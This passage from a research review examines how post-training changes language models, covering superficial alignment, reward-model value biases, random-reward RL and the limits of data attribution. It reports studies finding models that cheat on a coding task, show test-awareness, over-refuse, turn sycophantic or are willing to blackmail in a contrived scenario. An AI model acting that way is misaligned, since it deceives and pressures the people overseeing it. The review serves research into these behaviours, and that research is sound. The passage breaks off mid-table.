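| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 | 3.84 |
| 7B, LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| 7B, new last layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 7B Chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 0.85 | 4.34 |
| 13B, LIMA's examples | 11.4% | 51% | 0.91 | 4.61 |
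| 13B, new last layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 13B Chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The last layer alone produced the full improvement in toxicity and harm. Across both model sizes, it also produced 78 percent of the improvement in truthfulness and 58 percent in maths. Its share of the truthfulness gain was much higher in the smaller model (94 percent) than in the larger one (67 percent). LIMA's examples made both models slightly more toxic and harmful, which supports the forum post's doubts about whether a thousand examples are enough.

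A change in word choice can improve a model's maths. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the change in style led the model to write out the steps, but it didn't help with the addition. The problem asks for the total price of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new last layer, it started with "To find the total cost" and worked out each product correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model used the same steps and got the right total, 694.

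However, the last layer isn't small. It has about 131 million parameters in the 7-billion-parameter model, and it receives a representation of the whole text so far from the earlier layers. The new layer can refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones only if those layers represent the two differently. The safety result therefore suggests that the base model already distinguished these requests, and that tuning connected this distinction to refusal. This doesn't mean that refusing is just a matter of phrasing.

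### Some skills keep improving with more data

The strongest evidence against the corollary comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They used SFT to train several families of base models on maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take more than one step to answer. For each task they increased the number of examples, from 100 up to as many as 10,000 or so. If a small dataset is enough, scores should soon level off. Instead, they roughly followed a power law:

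P = a · D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula then gives a score of about 36 percent with 100 examples, 48 percent with 1,000 and 62 percent with 7,500.

The larger b is, the less extra data helps. Ten times as many examples multiply this model's maths score by 1.35. The factor is only 1.10 for coding, where b is 23.43, and 1.12 for instruction following with Dolly, a general dataset. So the corollary is closer to the truth for general instruction following than for maths. The power law can't hold indefinitely, because the formula for maths would predict a score above 100 percent past around 280,000 examples.

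Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. After about 100 examples, the models had mostly learned the expected format, but they kept making fewer reasoning errors as the dataset grew. So the hypothesis seems right at least about format, and a reader who only skimmed the answers could conclude that about 100 examples were enough.

A language model used as a judge can make the same mistake. The team tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test problems, and the maths copy solved 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84 percent of the time and the maths copy's less than 1 percent of the time. The judge did favour the more accurate model on multi-step questions, but its preference for the LIMA copy casts further doubt on the original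 LIMA comparison, which relied entirely on judgements of this kind.

Tuning can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on 100 news events that happened after the models' pretraining data ended. A model that had already practised multi-step questions then answered 55 percent of follow-up questions about these events correctly, up from 27 percent. This rules out the strictest reading of the hypothesis, that a model learns everything in pretraining, but Zhou and colleagues claimed only that it learns "almost" everything then.

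The maths results are ambiguous because a score that rises with more examples might mean either that the model is learning to reason or that it is getting better at using an ability it already had. Supporters and critics of the hypothesis can interpret the same curve differently because neither side has defined "knowledge" or "capability". The experiments also used only SFT, so it's unclear whether preference pairs would give a similar curve.

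### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, replaces these terms with something measurable. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. Without a language model, a program that solves 90 percent of school maths problems would presumably have to be very long, because it would need to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. If the program may use a pretrained model, it only has to contain whatever the model lacks. In symbols:

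C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T with access to model θ

On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program, which contain either a prompt, training examples on which the program first tunes the model, or the weights of a small adapter. They compressed the prompts and examples as far as possible and counted the bits.

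The three base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of uncompressed text) raised Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2 percent. A program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of a small photo, raised it to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

This framework settles some of the earlier disputes. Because the target score is part of the definition, the power law no longer contradicts the hypothesis. A few hundred bytes can produce most of the improvement, and each further point may still require much more information. The definition also lets us compare studies that used few examples, few adjustable numbers or only a prompt, since all of them had found short programs. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths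 and adapters at the longest. Chen and colleagues' new last layer did badly by this measure because it is large and still scores low. Its failure to match the chat model in maths is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the improvement is deep.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit for what counts as a short program or a high score, so the hypothesis is a matter of degree. They count only the finished program, not the work of finding it, which may take a large dataset and a lot of computation. Tuning also seems to do more than make existing abilities easier to reach. The best GSM8K score they could get from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, rose from 58.4 percent with the pretrained version to 82.8 percent after its developers' full tuning. However, that tuning included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain part of the increase.

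Very small updates can be enough when the starting model has already had some tuning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) and left the rest of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model unchanged. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the model's score from 76 to 91 percent, while SFT with the same 13 numbers raised it to 83 percent. Part of the gain may come from the test set-up, because the untrained model scores 88 percent on GSM8K elsewhere in the paper. But averaged across six maths tests, training 13 numbers still produced about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

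Morris and colleagues think reinforcement learning needs so little space because a right-or-wrong reward contains at most one bit of information, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce every word of an example, including the irrelevant ones. A preference label also contains at most one bit, so the labels for 10,000 pairs fit into 1,250 bytes. The wording of the responses contains more information, which DPO can also learn from. Still, a preference dataset seems much better suited to choosing between things a model can already do than to teaching it something new.

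### A version for safety

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, apply the idea to models that can carry out harmful requests. They propose that safety training teaches such a model to choose between complying and refusing, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. This avoids part of the argument about knowledge, because the model must already be able to do what it refuses to do.

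To test the idea, the researchers compared models' internal states after a harmful request alone, after the request plus the start of a refusal ("Sorry, I can't"), and after the request plus the start of an answer ("Here's how"). In safety-trained models, the state after the request alone was closer to the refusal state, whereas in other models it was closer to the answer state. They also removed parts of the models to see which mattered, and found that only 1.3 to 1.4 percent of the units served safety exclusively.

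If refusals depend on so little of a model, later training can easily damage them. Li and Kim found that further tuning often put these units to other uses, and that freezing 7.5 percent of the model's components preserved much of its safety. This may help explain why tuning on Chatbot Arena votes damaged safety so much in Ivison and colleagues' experiment. Li and Kim suggest that the word "superficial" might no longer apply if a model rechecked whether to refuse at every token, which would make it harder to trick with a compliant opening.

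### Many datasets can make the same selection

The evidence suggests that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and many of the possible ways to respond, and that tuning makes some of those responses much more likely. Tuning can also add facts and improve skills, especially when it uses thousands of examples of the same task.

This helps explain why small preference datasets have such similar effects. If a model can already write clear, polite, well-organised answers, a dataset only has to favour them. Most preference datasets do, so they select much the same behaviour. Three examples in a prompt can produce a decent first reply, and a hundred can fix the format of a maths solution, so even a few thousand pairs are more than enough. SFT has usually done most of this selection before preference tuning starts, which leaves the pairs even less to change.

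In maths, by contrast, models keep improving with more examples of the right kind. This fits the earlier finding that models with similar average scores can differ by ten points or more in maths or programming. Different datasets should produce the most similar results on skills that a model picks up from a few examples of almost anything.

In these studies, "superficial" describes how little information tuning has to add, or how few tokens or layers it has to change, not how much the change matters. The term therefore doesn't imply that values are a matter of style. A base model that can argue for and against a car ban needs roughly one bit to settle on a side, and the prompt "argue against the ban" provides it. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, that is about as superficial as a change can be, but it reverses the advice the user gets. Similarly, a new last layer may be enough to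 change whether a model helps someone drug a neighbour's dog, but that is more than a change of tone.

Most of these experiments cover maths, coding, helpfulness, truthfulness and refusals, not values. Lake and colleagues did look at stances, and found that the chat model differed clearly from its base model because it usually presented both sides of a dispute instead of picking one. The base model could already give both kinds of answer, so the change counts as selection, but a user who wanted a recommendation would notice it.

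Tuning could select a model's values as easily as its use of headings, and some researchers think it selects a whole character. Tuning on popular preference datasets rarely selects values, because few of their pairs consistently favour one side of a contested question.

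## How much of the result comes from the starting model?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers kept the starting model fixed and changed the preference data. When the tuned models turned out alike, it might have been because the datasets taught similar things, or because the starting model had already determined most of the result. Keeping the data fixed and changing the model helps distinguish these explanations.

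The starting model can influence the result in two ways. It usually serves as the reference model, so the objective keeps the tuned model close to it. If developers use a separate reward model, that also starts as a language model and may favour some answers over others before training on any preference pairs.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a direct way to find out what a reward model favours. They gave the model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Sorting the scores shows which one-token answers score highest and lowest, without the risk of missing any through sampling.

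One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama model favored versions of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of Llama or Gemma accounted for just over a quarter of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a general pattern. They asked ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They classified the answers using psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of concern. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success", "ability" and "freedom", and "communion" covers relationships,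 with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

When the question was about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Familiarity alone wouldn't explain the reversal, because a model that simply gave high scores to familiar words would rank them highly for both questions.

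Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens for both the Gemma and Llama models, but by a wider margin for Gemma. On average, the Gemma models' top ten contained five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten contained 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues also found differences with a second dictionary, which sorts words by moral concern. Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as answers to the positive questions, while Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. This evidence is weaker, because only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher for both kinds of question, so those results may partly reflect a tendency to rank these words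 highly whatever the question.

### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from an instruction-tuned model, which has already been through SFT and often preference tuning, so the difference could come from Meta's and Google's own tuning. To check, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) assign to agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. They found the same pattern in the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so at least part of the difference existed before any tuning.

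They also compared the two language models by treating the difference between them as a reward. The calculation behind DPO's implicit reward works for any two models. If Gemma is the reference model and Llama is the supposed result of tuning, the reward that would turn one into the other is, apart from a scaling factor and a term that depends only on the prompt,

log[p_Llama(y|x) / p_Gemma(y|x)]

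This ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under Llama and one in a quintillion under Gemma gets a score of 13.8, although no user will see it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ (p_Llama + p_Gemma) · log(p_Llama / p_Gemma)

The improbable token now scores almost zero, while a token with a probability of 40 percent under Llama and 10 percent under Gemma scores 0.35. To check the score, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "duty", and the score identified all ten.

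For "the greatest thing ever", the token that leaned furthest towards Llama was "Freedom". The one that leaned furthest towards Gemma was the marker for bold text, followed by "Love", so the largest difference between the two models was in formatting, with values close behind. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models and seven Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size.

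### How much preference data does it take to narrow the gap?

The ten published reward models differ in size and training method as well as starting model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own for a cleaner comparison. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of the same small Llama and Gemma models and used identical data and settings for both. One dataset was the second version of Skywork-Reward, with about 77,000 pairs. The other was Unified Feedback, a separate collection of about 850,000 pairs, from which they took subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000.

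In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. The Gemma model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" and "teachers" lower. The Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The same pairs thus moved the two models towards each other. Ivison and colleagues' small datasets did not show this convergence, but even here it was only partial. Some of it might have occurred because training weakened each model's initial habits, rather than because the pairs favoured a particular balance between agency and communion.

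The choice of dataset made little difference to the final gap, but the number of pairs mattered more. Reducing the gap substantially took about 100,000 pairs, so a developer who uses 10,000 or 50,000 can expect the starting model to noticeably affect the result. The exact threshold is uncertain because the team fixed the random seeds and did not measure how results vary between seeds.

The threshold also doesn't seem to apply to every model or method. In an additional experiment, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. Its preference didn't weaken at all during training on Skywork, and a clear gap between it and the Llama model remained after 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. Two reward models that Yang and colleagues built in 2024, one on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. But their training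 method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, and may have preserved its biases too. Christian and colleagues didn't test that explanation separately.

### What one-word answers leave out

People rarely ask a chatbot for one-word answers, and reward models rarely train on them. The average response in Skywork-Reward is more than 500 tokens long, so its preference pairs contain little direct evidence about whether "love" is a better answer than "freedom". With so little evidence, a reward model probably relies on what its starting model learned. Tests that use one-word answers may therefore overstate how much a reward model inherits when it scores full-length replies, such as advice on whether to move abroad for a job.

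Some of the highest-scoring answers are also very strange. After training on Skywork, the Qwen reward model gave its highest score to the token "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a piece of "merchantability", a common word in software licences. A language model tuned with this reward model would be unlikely to give this answer, because the reference model gives the token almost no probability and the KL penalty discourages such a large change.

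Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond single tokens. In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues used an automated search to build high-scoring answers of several tokens, and these showed the same broad tendencies. But the 2026 experiments did not use the reward models to tune a chatbot, so they didn't measure how much of the difference would reach users. The closest evidence comes from a study by Murthy and colleagues, which Christian and colleagues cite. It tracked how language models trade off values during preference tuning, and also found that gaps between starting models narrowed but did not close.

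### Choosing a reward model or choosing a group of people

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared reward models' opinions with those of different groups of people. Elle turned survey questions and PRISM conversations into multiple-choice questions, had seven reward models score every option, and converted the scores into percentages. The alignment score measures how closely a model's percentages match the distribution of people's answers, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

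Alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for the worst reward model to 0.930 for the best. The choice of reward model affected the score more than the choice of demographic group did. Describing a group in the prompt made little difference and often slightly worsened the match with that group.

These results show that reward models differ, but not that their starting models are the reason. The seven models come from five developers and also differ in size, training method and, to some extent, preference data. Converting the scores to percentages could also account for part of the range. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores gets nearly equal percentages, which are seldom very far from those of a population with divided opinions, so it could look well aligned without favouring any particular option.

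The models agreed much more about which groups they matched best. On 493 questions from US opinion surveys, the rankings of demographic groups had an average correlation of 0.67 between models. They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The developers started from several language models, so a single shared starting model can't explain this similarity. Shared preference data might explain part of it, because several developers used overlapping public datasets, including HH-RLHF. The models' pretraining text may overlap too. Or some groups' answers may simply be more evenly spread, which would bring them closer to any model without strong opinions.

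### Gemini with and without the later stages

For preference tuning, the starting model is usually an SFT model, so its behaviour depends on both pretraining and SFT. In a 2026 research update, the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind asked how much the stages after SFT change the model. They applied only Gemini's usual SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production versions.

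One set of tests presented dilemmas and measured how often the model made the wrong choice and how often it seemed aware it was being tested. Another measured refusals of harmless requests and unsafe answers to harmful ones. In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm and could cheat instead. Automated graders also looked for problems in the models' responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

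The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" scores on these tests, which surprised the team. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and that SFT is a good place to intervene. They cautioned against applying the result to other model families and said it might change in future versions of Gemini.

The comparison doesn't separate pretraining from SFT, so it can't show how much of the result came from the base model. It may also understate the role of reinforcement learning. If earlier Gemini models that had been through every training stage wrote some of the SFT examples, training on those examples would pass on some effects of the later stages. The tests also didn't measure positions on contested questions, and models with similar rates of unsafe answers could still differ on those.

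Bhatia and colleagues' results partly agree with the Gemini comparison, as SFT usually moved their models' stances more than ordinary preference tuning did. But in other cases, later stages have changed a model's values. *Where do LLM values come from*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ChatGPT becoming sycophantic after tuning on human preferences, and notes that this can happen even when every dataset is meant to teach good traits. In Olmo 3, some expressed values shifted during DPO. Training on Chatbot Arena votes made Ivison and colleagues' model much less safe, although it had the same SFT as the models tuned on the other 12 datasets. The Gemini result therefore describes one company's pipeline, in which the data used in later stages presumably agreed with the SFT examples. Data that conflict with the SFT examples can have a much larger effect.

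### Rewards from a coin toss

An extreme way to test the starting model's influence is to remove all useful information from the training signal. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Normally, a model writes several solutions to each problem and gets a reward for every correct one. In this experiment, each solution had a 50 percent chance of getting a reward, whether or not it was correct.

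Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 points. Rewarding selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers rarely helped Llama or OLMo 2 models and sometimes made them worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did so in 65 percent of them, although it could not run the code. It got 61 percent of the solutions with code right, compared with 28 percent of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 95 percent. Simply making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same opening cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from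 36.8 to 15.2 percent, so the usefulness of writing code depended on the model.

It's still unclear why random rewards would strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping causes this, because its limit is proportional to a token's current probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 60 percent can gain 12 percentage points, while one at 1 percent can gain only 0.2. Even random updates might then favour the model's existing tendencies.

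Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of the tokens, and the Qwen model often improved when they switched it off. They also found gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. They think the result depends on how good the model already is at the problems, because a stronger model writes fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded at random.

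Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, that Qwen's training data included the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6 percent of them word for word, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave steady gains and random rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorisation in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. On another benchmark, where the Qwen model showed no such signs, its gains were small, but it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

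But memorisation can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated problems and two versions of the same OLMo 2 model. The earlier version came from the end of pretraining, and the later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens, about 0.1 percent more text, from a mixture that included task-focused data. Both then trained on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards. When the solutions came from the later version, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 2.9. When they came from the earlier version, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6.

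Individual runs varied widely. One run of the later version ended at 80 percent, far above the average. At some other points in OLMo 2's training, random rewards lowered the average score. Even so, identical training data had very different effects on two models that differed only slightly in their earlier training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, leaves the cause of the gains an open question but notes that the competing studies agree that what a model has already learned is important.

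These experiments show that a higher score after tuning doesn't prove that the model learned the skill from the data. However, they used random rewards rather than preference pairs, and random labels would mostly cancel out in DPO. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiment, where pairs of computer programs raised a Llama model's truthfulness score, the tuning may similarly have strengthened a useful tendency unrelated to the topic of the pairs.

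### How much of the similarity can a shared start explain?

A shared starting model may explain most of the similarity in average benchmark scores after tuning on small, general datasets. None of the six small datasets that Ivison and colleagues used moved their model's average by more than 1.2 points, so the averages were bound to be close, whatever the datasets contained.

Djuhera and colleagues varied both the model and the data, which allows a rough comparison of their effects. Before preference tuning, the average scores of their Llama and Qwen models differed by 6.5 points. Changing the dataset moved the average by at most 3.8 points within either family, and the lowest-scoring tuned Qwen model still scored three points higher than the highest-scoring tuned Llama model. The model mattered more for the average, though the dataset mattered more for some individual skills.

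A shared starting model explains much less well why different datasets move a model in the same direction. All five of Djuhera and colleagues' datasets improved both Llama and Qwen on the same four tests, despite the models' different pretraining. Both models had received the same SFT, which may have left them with the same weaknesses, but the datasets' shared preference for clear, direct answers is at least as plausible an explanation. Training from the same model can also lead to different results. Bhatia and colleagues started from one SFT model and made it mostly support or mostly oppose abortion by reversing the labels.

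There is less evidence on values. In Christian and colleagues' runs, switching between Llama and Gemma affected the balance between agency and communion more than switching between two preference datasets did, at least below about 100,000 pairs. But they tested only two datasets, neither of which was designed to change that balance. None of these studies trained several starting models on many small preference datasets, repeated the runs with different seeds, and also measured stances. Without such an experiment, we can't say what percentage of the similarity comes from the starting model.

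## Can behaviour be traced to particular training examples?

Data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour, which comparing whole models can't show. If two datasets have similar effects because each contains a few hundred examples of the same kind, attribution should be able to identify those examples. But if thousands of very different examples could each produce the effect, it may not identify any of them, even though the data as a whole clearly had an effect.

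The obvious test is to remove an example, train the model again and compare the results. Testing each of 10,000 preference pairs this way would take 10,000 training runs, and the effect of one pair would usually be smaller than the variation between random seeds. Researchers therefore estimate the effect from a model they have already trained.

### The influence of one pair

An influence function estimates how a chosen loss would change if one training example counted slightly more. The chosen loss could be the model's error on a set of test pairs. Suppose that example i gets a small extra weight ε and that training then finds the new optimum. The influence is the rate at which the chosen loss L changes as ε increases from zero:

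influence of i on L = −∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

Here ℓ_i is the loss on the training example. The gradients ∇L and ∇ℓ_i list how much each loss changes with each model parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this formula to reward models. The loss on a preference pair is −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. Putting its gradient into the formula gives

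influence = σ(r(x,y_l) − r(x,y_w)) · ∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ [∇r(x,y_w) − ∇r(x,y_l)]

The first factor is a weight like the one in DPO, so a pair the model already ranks correctly with confidence has little influence. The bracket at the end is the direction in which the pair pushes the parameters, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move. One pair can move a parameter further where the training loss is flat than where it curves steeply and the other examples hold the parameter in place. ∇L converts the movement into a change in the chosen loss. A negative influence means extra weight on the pair would reduce that loss, so the pair is helpful, and a positive influence means it is harmful.

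For a model with only one parameter, if the weight is 0.5, ∇L is 2, H is 4 and the bracket is 6, the influence is 0.5 × 2 × ¼ × 6 = 1.5. Removing one of 15,000 pairs is equivalent to setting ε to −1/15,000, so the chosen loss should fall by about 0.0001.

### Finding biased labels

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. Min and colleagues trained only a small adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but the adapter alone has 42 million parameters, so its Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries. They used an existing approximation called DataInf, which replaces the Hessian calculation with comparisons between the gradients of different examples.

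Storing the gradients was still a problem because each pair required 160 megabytes. The team shuffled each gradient's entries, applied a random projection and added up the results in equal-sized groups. This cut the size to 256 kilobytes while roughly preserving the comparisons that DataInf needs. For 100,000 pairs, the total time fell from 28.8 hours to 11.1. Nearly all of the remaining time was spent computing and compressing the gradients, while calculating the influence scores took 92 seconds.

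To test the method, the team took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and swapped some labels to imitate biased raters. They changed 6.56 percent of the labels in one version to favour longer responses, and 4.17 percent in another to favour sycophantic ones. They then looked for pairs that increased the reward model's loss on a separate test set, in which the chosen responses were helpful and either concise or free of sycophancy.

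The scores ranked a randomly picked altered pair above a randomly picked unaltered one 80 percent of the time for length and 71 percent of the time for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50 percent, and other ranking methods reached about 60. Human annotators also checked the 100 pairs that the length test flagged most strongly in the original dataset, which had no artificial swaps. They judged 47 mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

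The method is useful for checking labels, but the developer has to know which bias to look for. About 50 test pairs were enough, provided they resembled the training data. When the test pairs came from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the 80 percent fell to 62 percent. The task was relatively easy because the altered labels were a small minority that conflicted with a clearly defined standard.

It is less certain that influence scores identify causes in general. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the method against known causes. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, and checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The highest-scoring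 examples were relevant on average but often lacked the construction or fact.

*Concept Influence* describes a similar problem. Ordinary influence functions can favour examples that share incidental words with the test prompt, such as tax or legal terms. When they are used to find out why a model supports a car ban, the top results might be about traffic and contain no opinion. The paper proposes measuring an example's influence on a concept inside the model instead of on one particular answer.

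### A thousand examples, none of them necessary

Even perfectly accurate influence scores would miss some causes. Suppose that 1,000 examples in a dataset show a trait, such as presenting both sides of a dispute, and that any 100 of them are enough to teach it. Removing one example, or even 50, leaves more than enough for the model to learn the trait. Each example therefore has almost no individual influence, and the 1,000 scores add up to almost nothing, although removing all 1,000 examples would remove the trait.

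Filtering has the same problem. A filter that finds 90 percent of these 1,000 examples leaves 100, which is enough to teach the trait.

Redundancy may also help explain why different datasets have similar effects. If any 100 examples of clear, structured answers are enough, most popular preference datasets contain far more than that, and a developer could remove a large part of one without noticing any difference in the model's style.

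Statisticians know the general problem well. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that in linear regression, adding up the influences of individual examples can fail to identify the most influential group, even when every individual estimate is correct. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) calls examples "masked" if they look unimportant until others are removed.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, propose a correction. The usual estimate for removing a group S from N examples is the sum of the individual effects, and they add a second term:

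change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀ u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

Here f is the chosen loss, u_S is the sum of the parameter shifts from removing each example, and H_f describes how f curves. The second term grows quickly when the examples push the model in the same direction. In six small experiments, the corrected estimates matched the results of retraining better than the usual estimates. The team also used the method to choose SFT examples for a Llama model, and it beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence did worse than choosing at random, probably because many were near-duplicates.

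The correction still relies on the slope and curvature of the loss around the fully trained model. In the case with 1,000 redundant examples, both would be almost zero, so the correction would presumably miss the point at which the trait disappears. Finding that point reliably requires removing large groups of examples and retraining.

### Removing the most suspicious tenth

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, did this for seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They started from an Olmo 3 model that had finished midtraining but not supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and trained an adapter on 25,000 SFT examples, about one percent of the full dataset.

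For each behaviour, researchers ranked the 25,000 examples with several methods, including influence functions and a language model that read every example. They removed the top 10 or 25 percent, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. For most behaviours, targeted removal reduced the behaviour no more than random removal did. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10 percent didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. The clear exception was refusal, which targeted removal did reduce.

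Attribution can work when the cause of a behaviour is one distinct source that a reader could recognise. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model behave badly on other topics, with 6,000 harmless conversations. After training on the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to 18.7 percent of test questions. Removing half of the examples at random lowered this to 13.9 percent, and removing the half that influence functions ranked highest lowered it to 12.2 percent. The language model identified 97 percent of the bad examples, and removing the examples it chose lowered the rate to zero.

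The other behaviours seem to have no such source. When Rosser and Lee trained only on programming problems, the model still started to lean liberal and present both sides. Every behaviour except refusal became more common, though bold text and validating feelings increased less than they did with the full data.

Rosser and Lee suspect that midtraining had already taught the model how an assistant behaves, and that almost any SFT data brings out all of that behaviour. Starting the untuned model's reasoning with "Okay," was enough to move its answers towards those of the tuned model. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of Olmo 3, from before midtraining.

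But their training runs were short. Only 49 percent of the tuned model's answers passed a basic test of whether an assistant could have written them, compared with 98 percent for the published Olmo 3 model. Some apparent changes in behaviour may therefore reflect how well each run taught the model to answer as an assistant. For example, one model trained on filtered data seemed to have lost its tendency to mention ethical frameworks, but it scored like an untuned model on everything else too.

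### Swapping responses instead of deleting them

In a later update, from 2026, the Google DeepMind team that compared SFT-only and production versions of Gemini investigated why filtering fails. They studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT: doubting that the year is really 2026 ("date confusion"), being willing to use blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressing negative emotion when a user keeps saying that its answers are wrong.

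The team listed seven possible reasons why removing the responses that show a trait doesn't remove the trait:

| Explanation | How the trait would survive filtering |
|---|---|
| Mild examples | Some responses show the trait too faintly for the filter to notice |
| Subliminal learning | Responses carry hidden traces of the model that wrote them, even when their content is unrelated to the trait |
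| A persona from pretraining | SFT identifies the model as Gemini, and it adopts what it learned about Gemini in pretraining |
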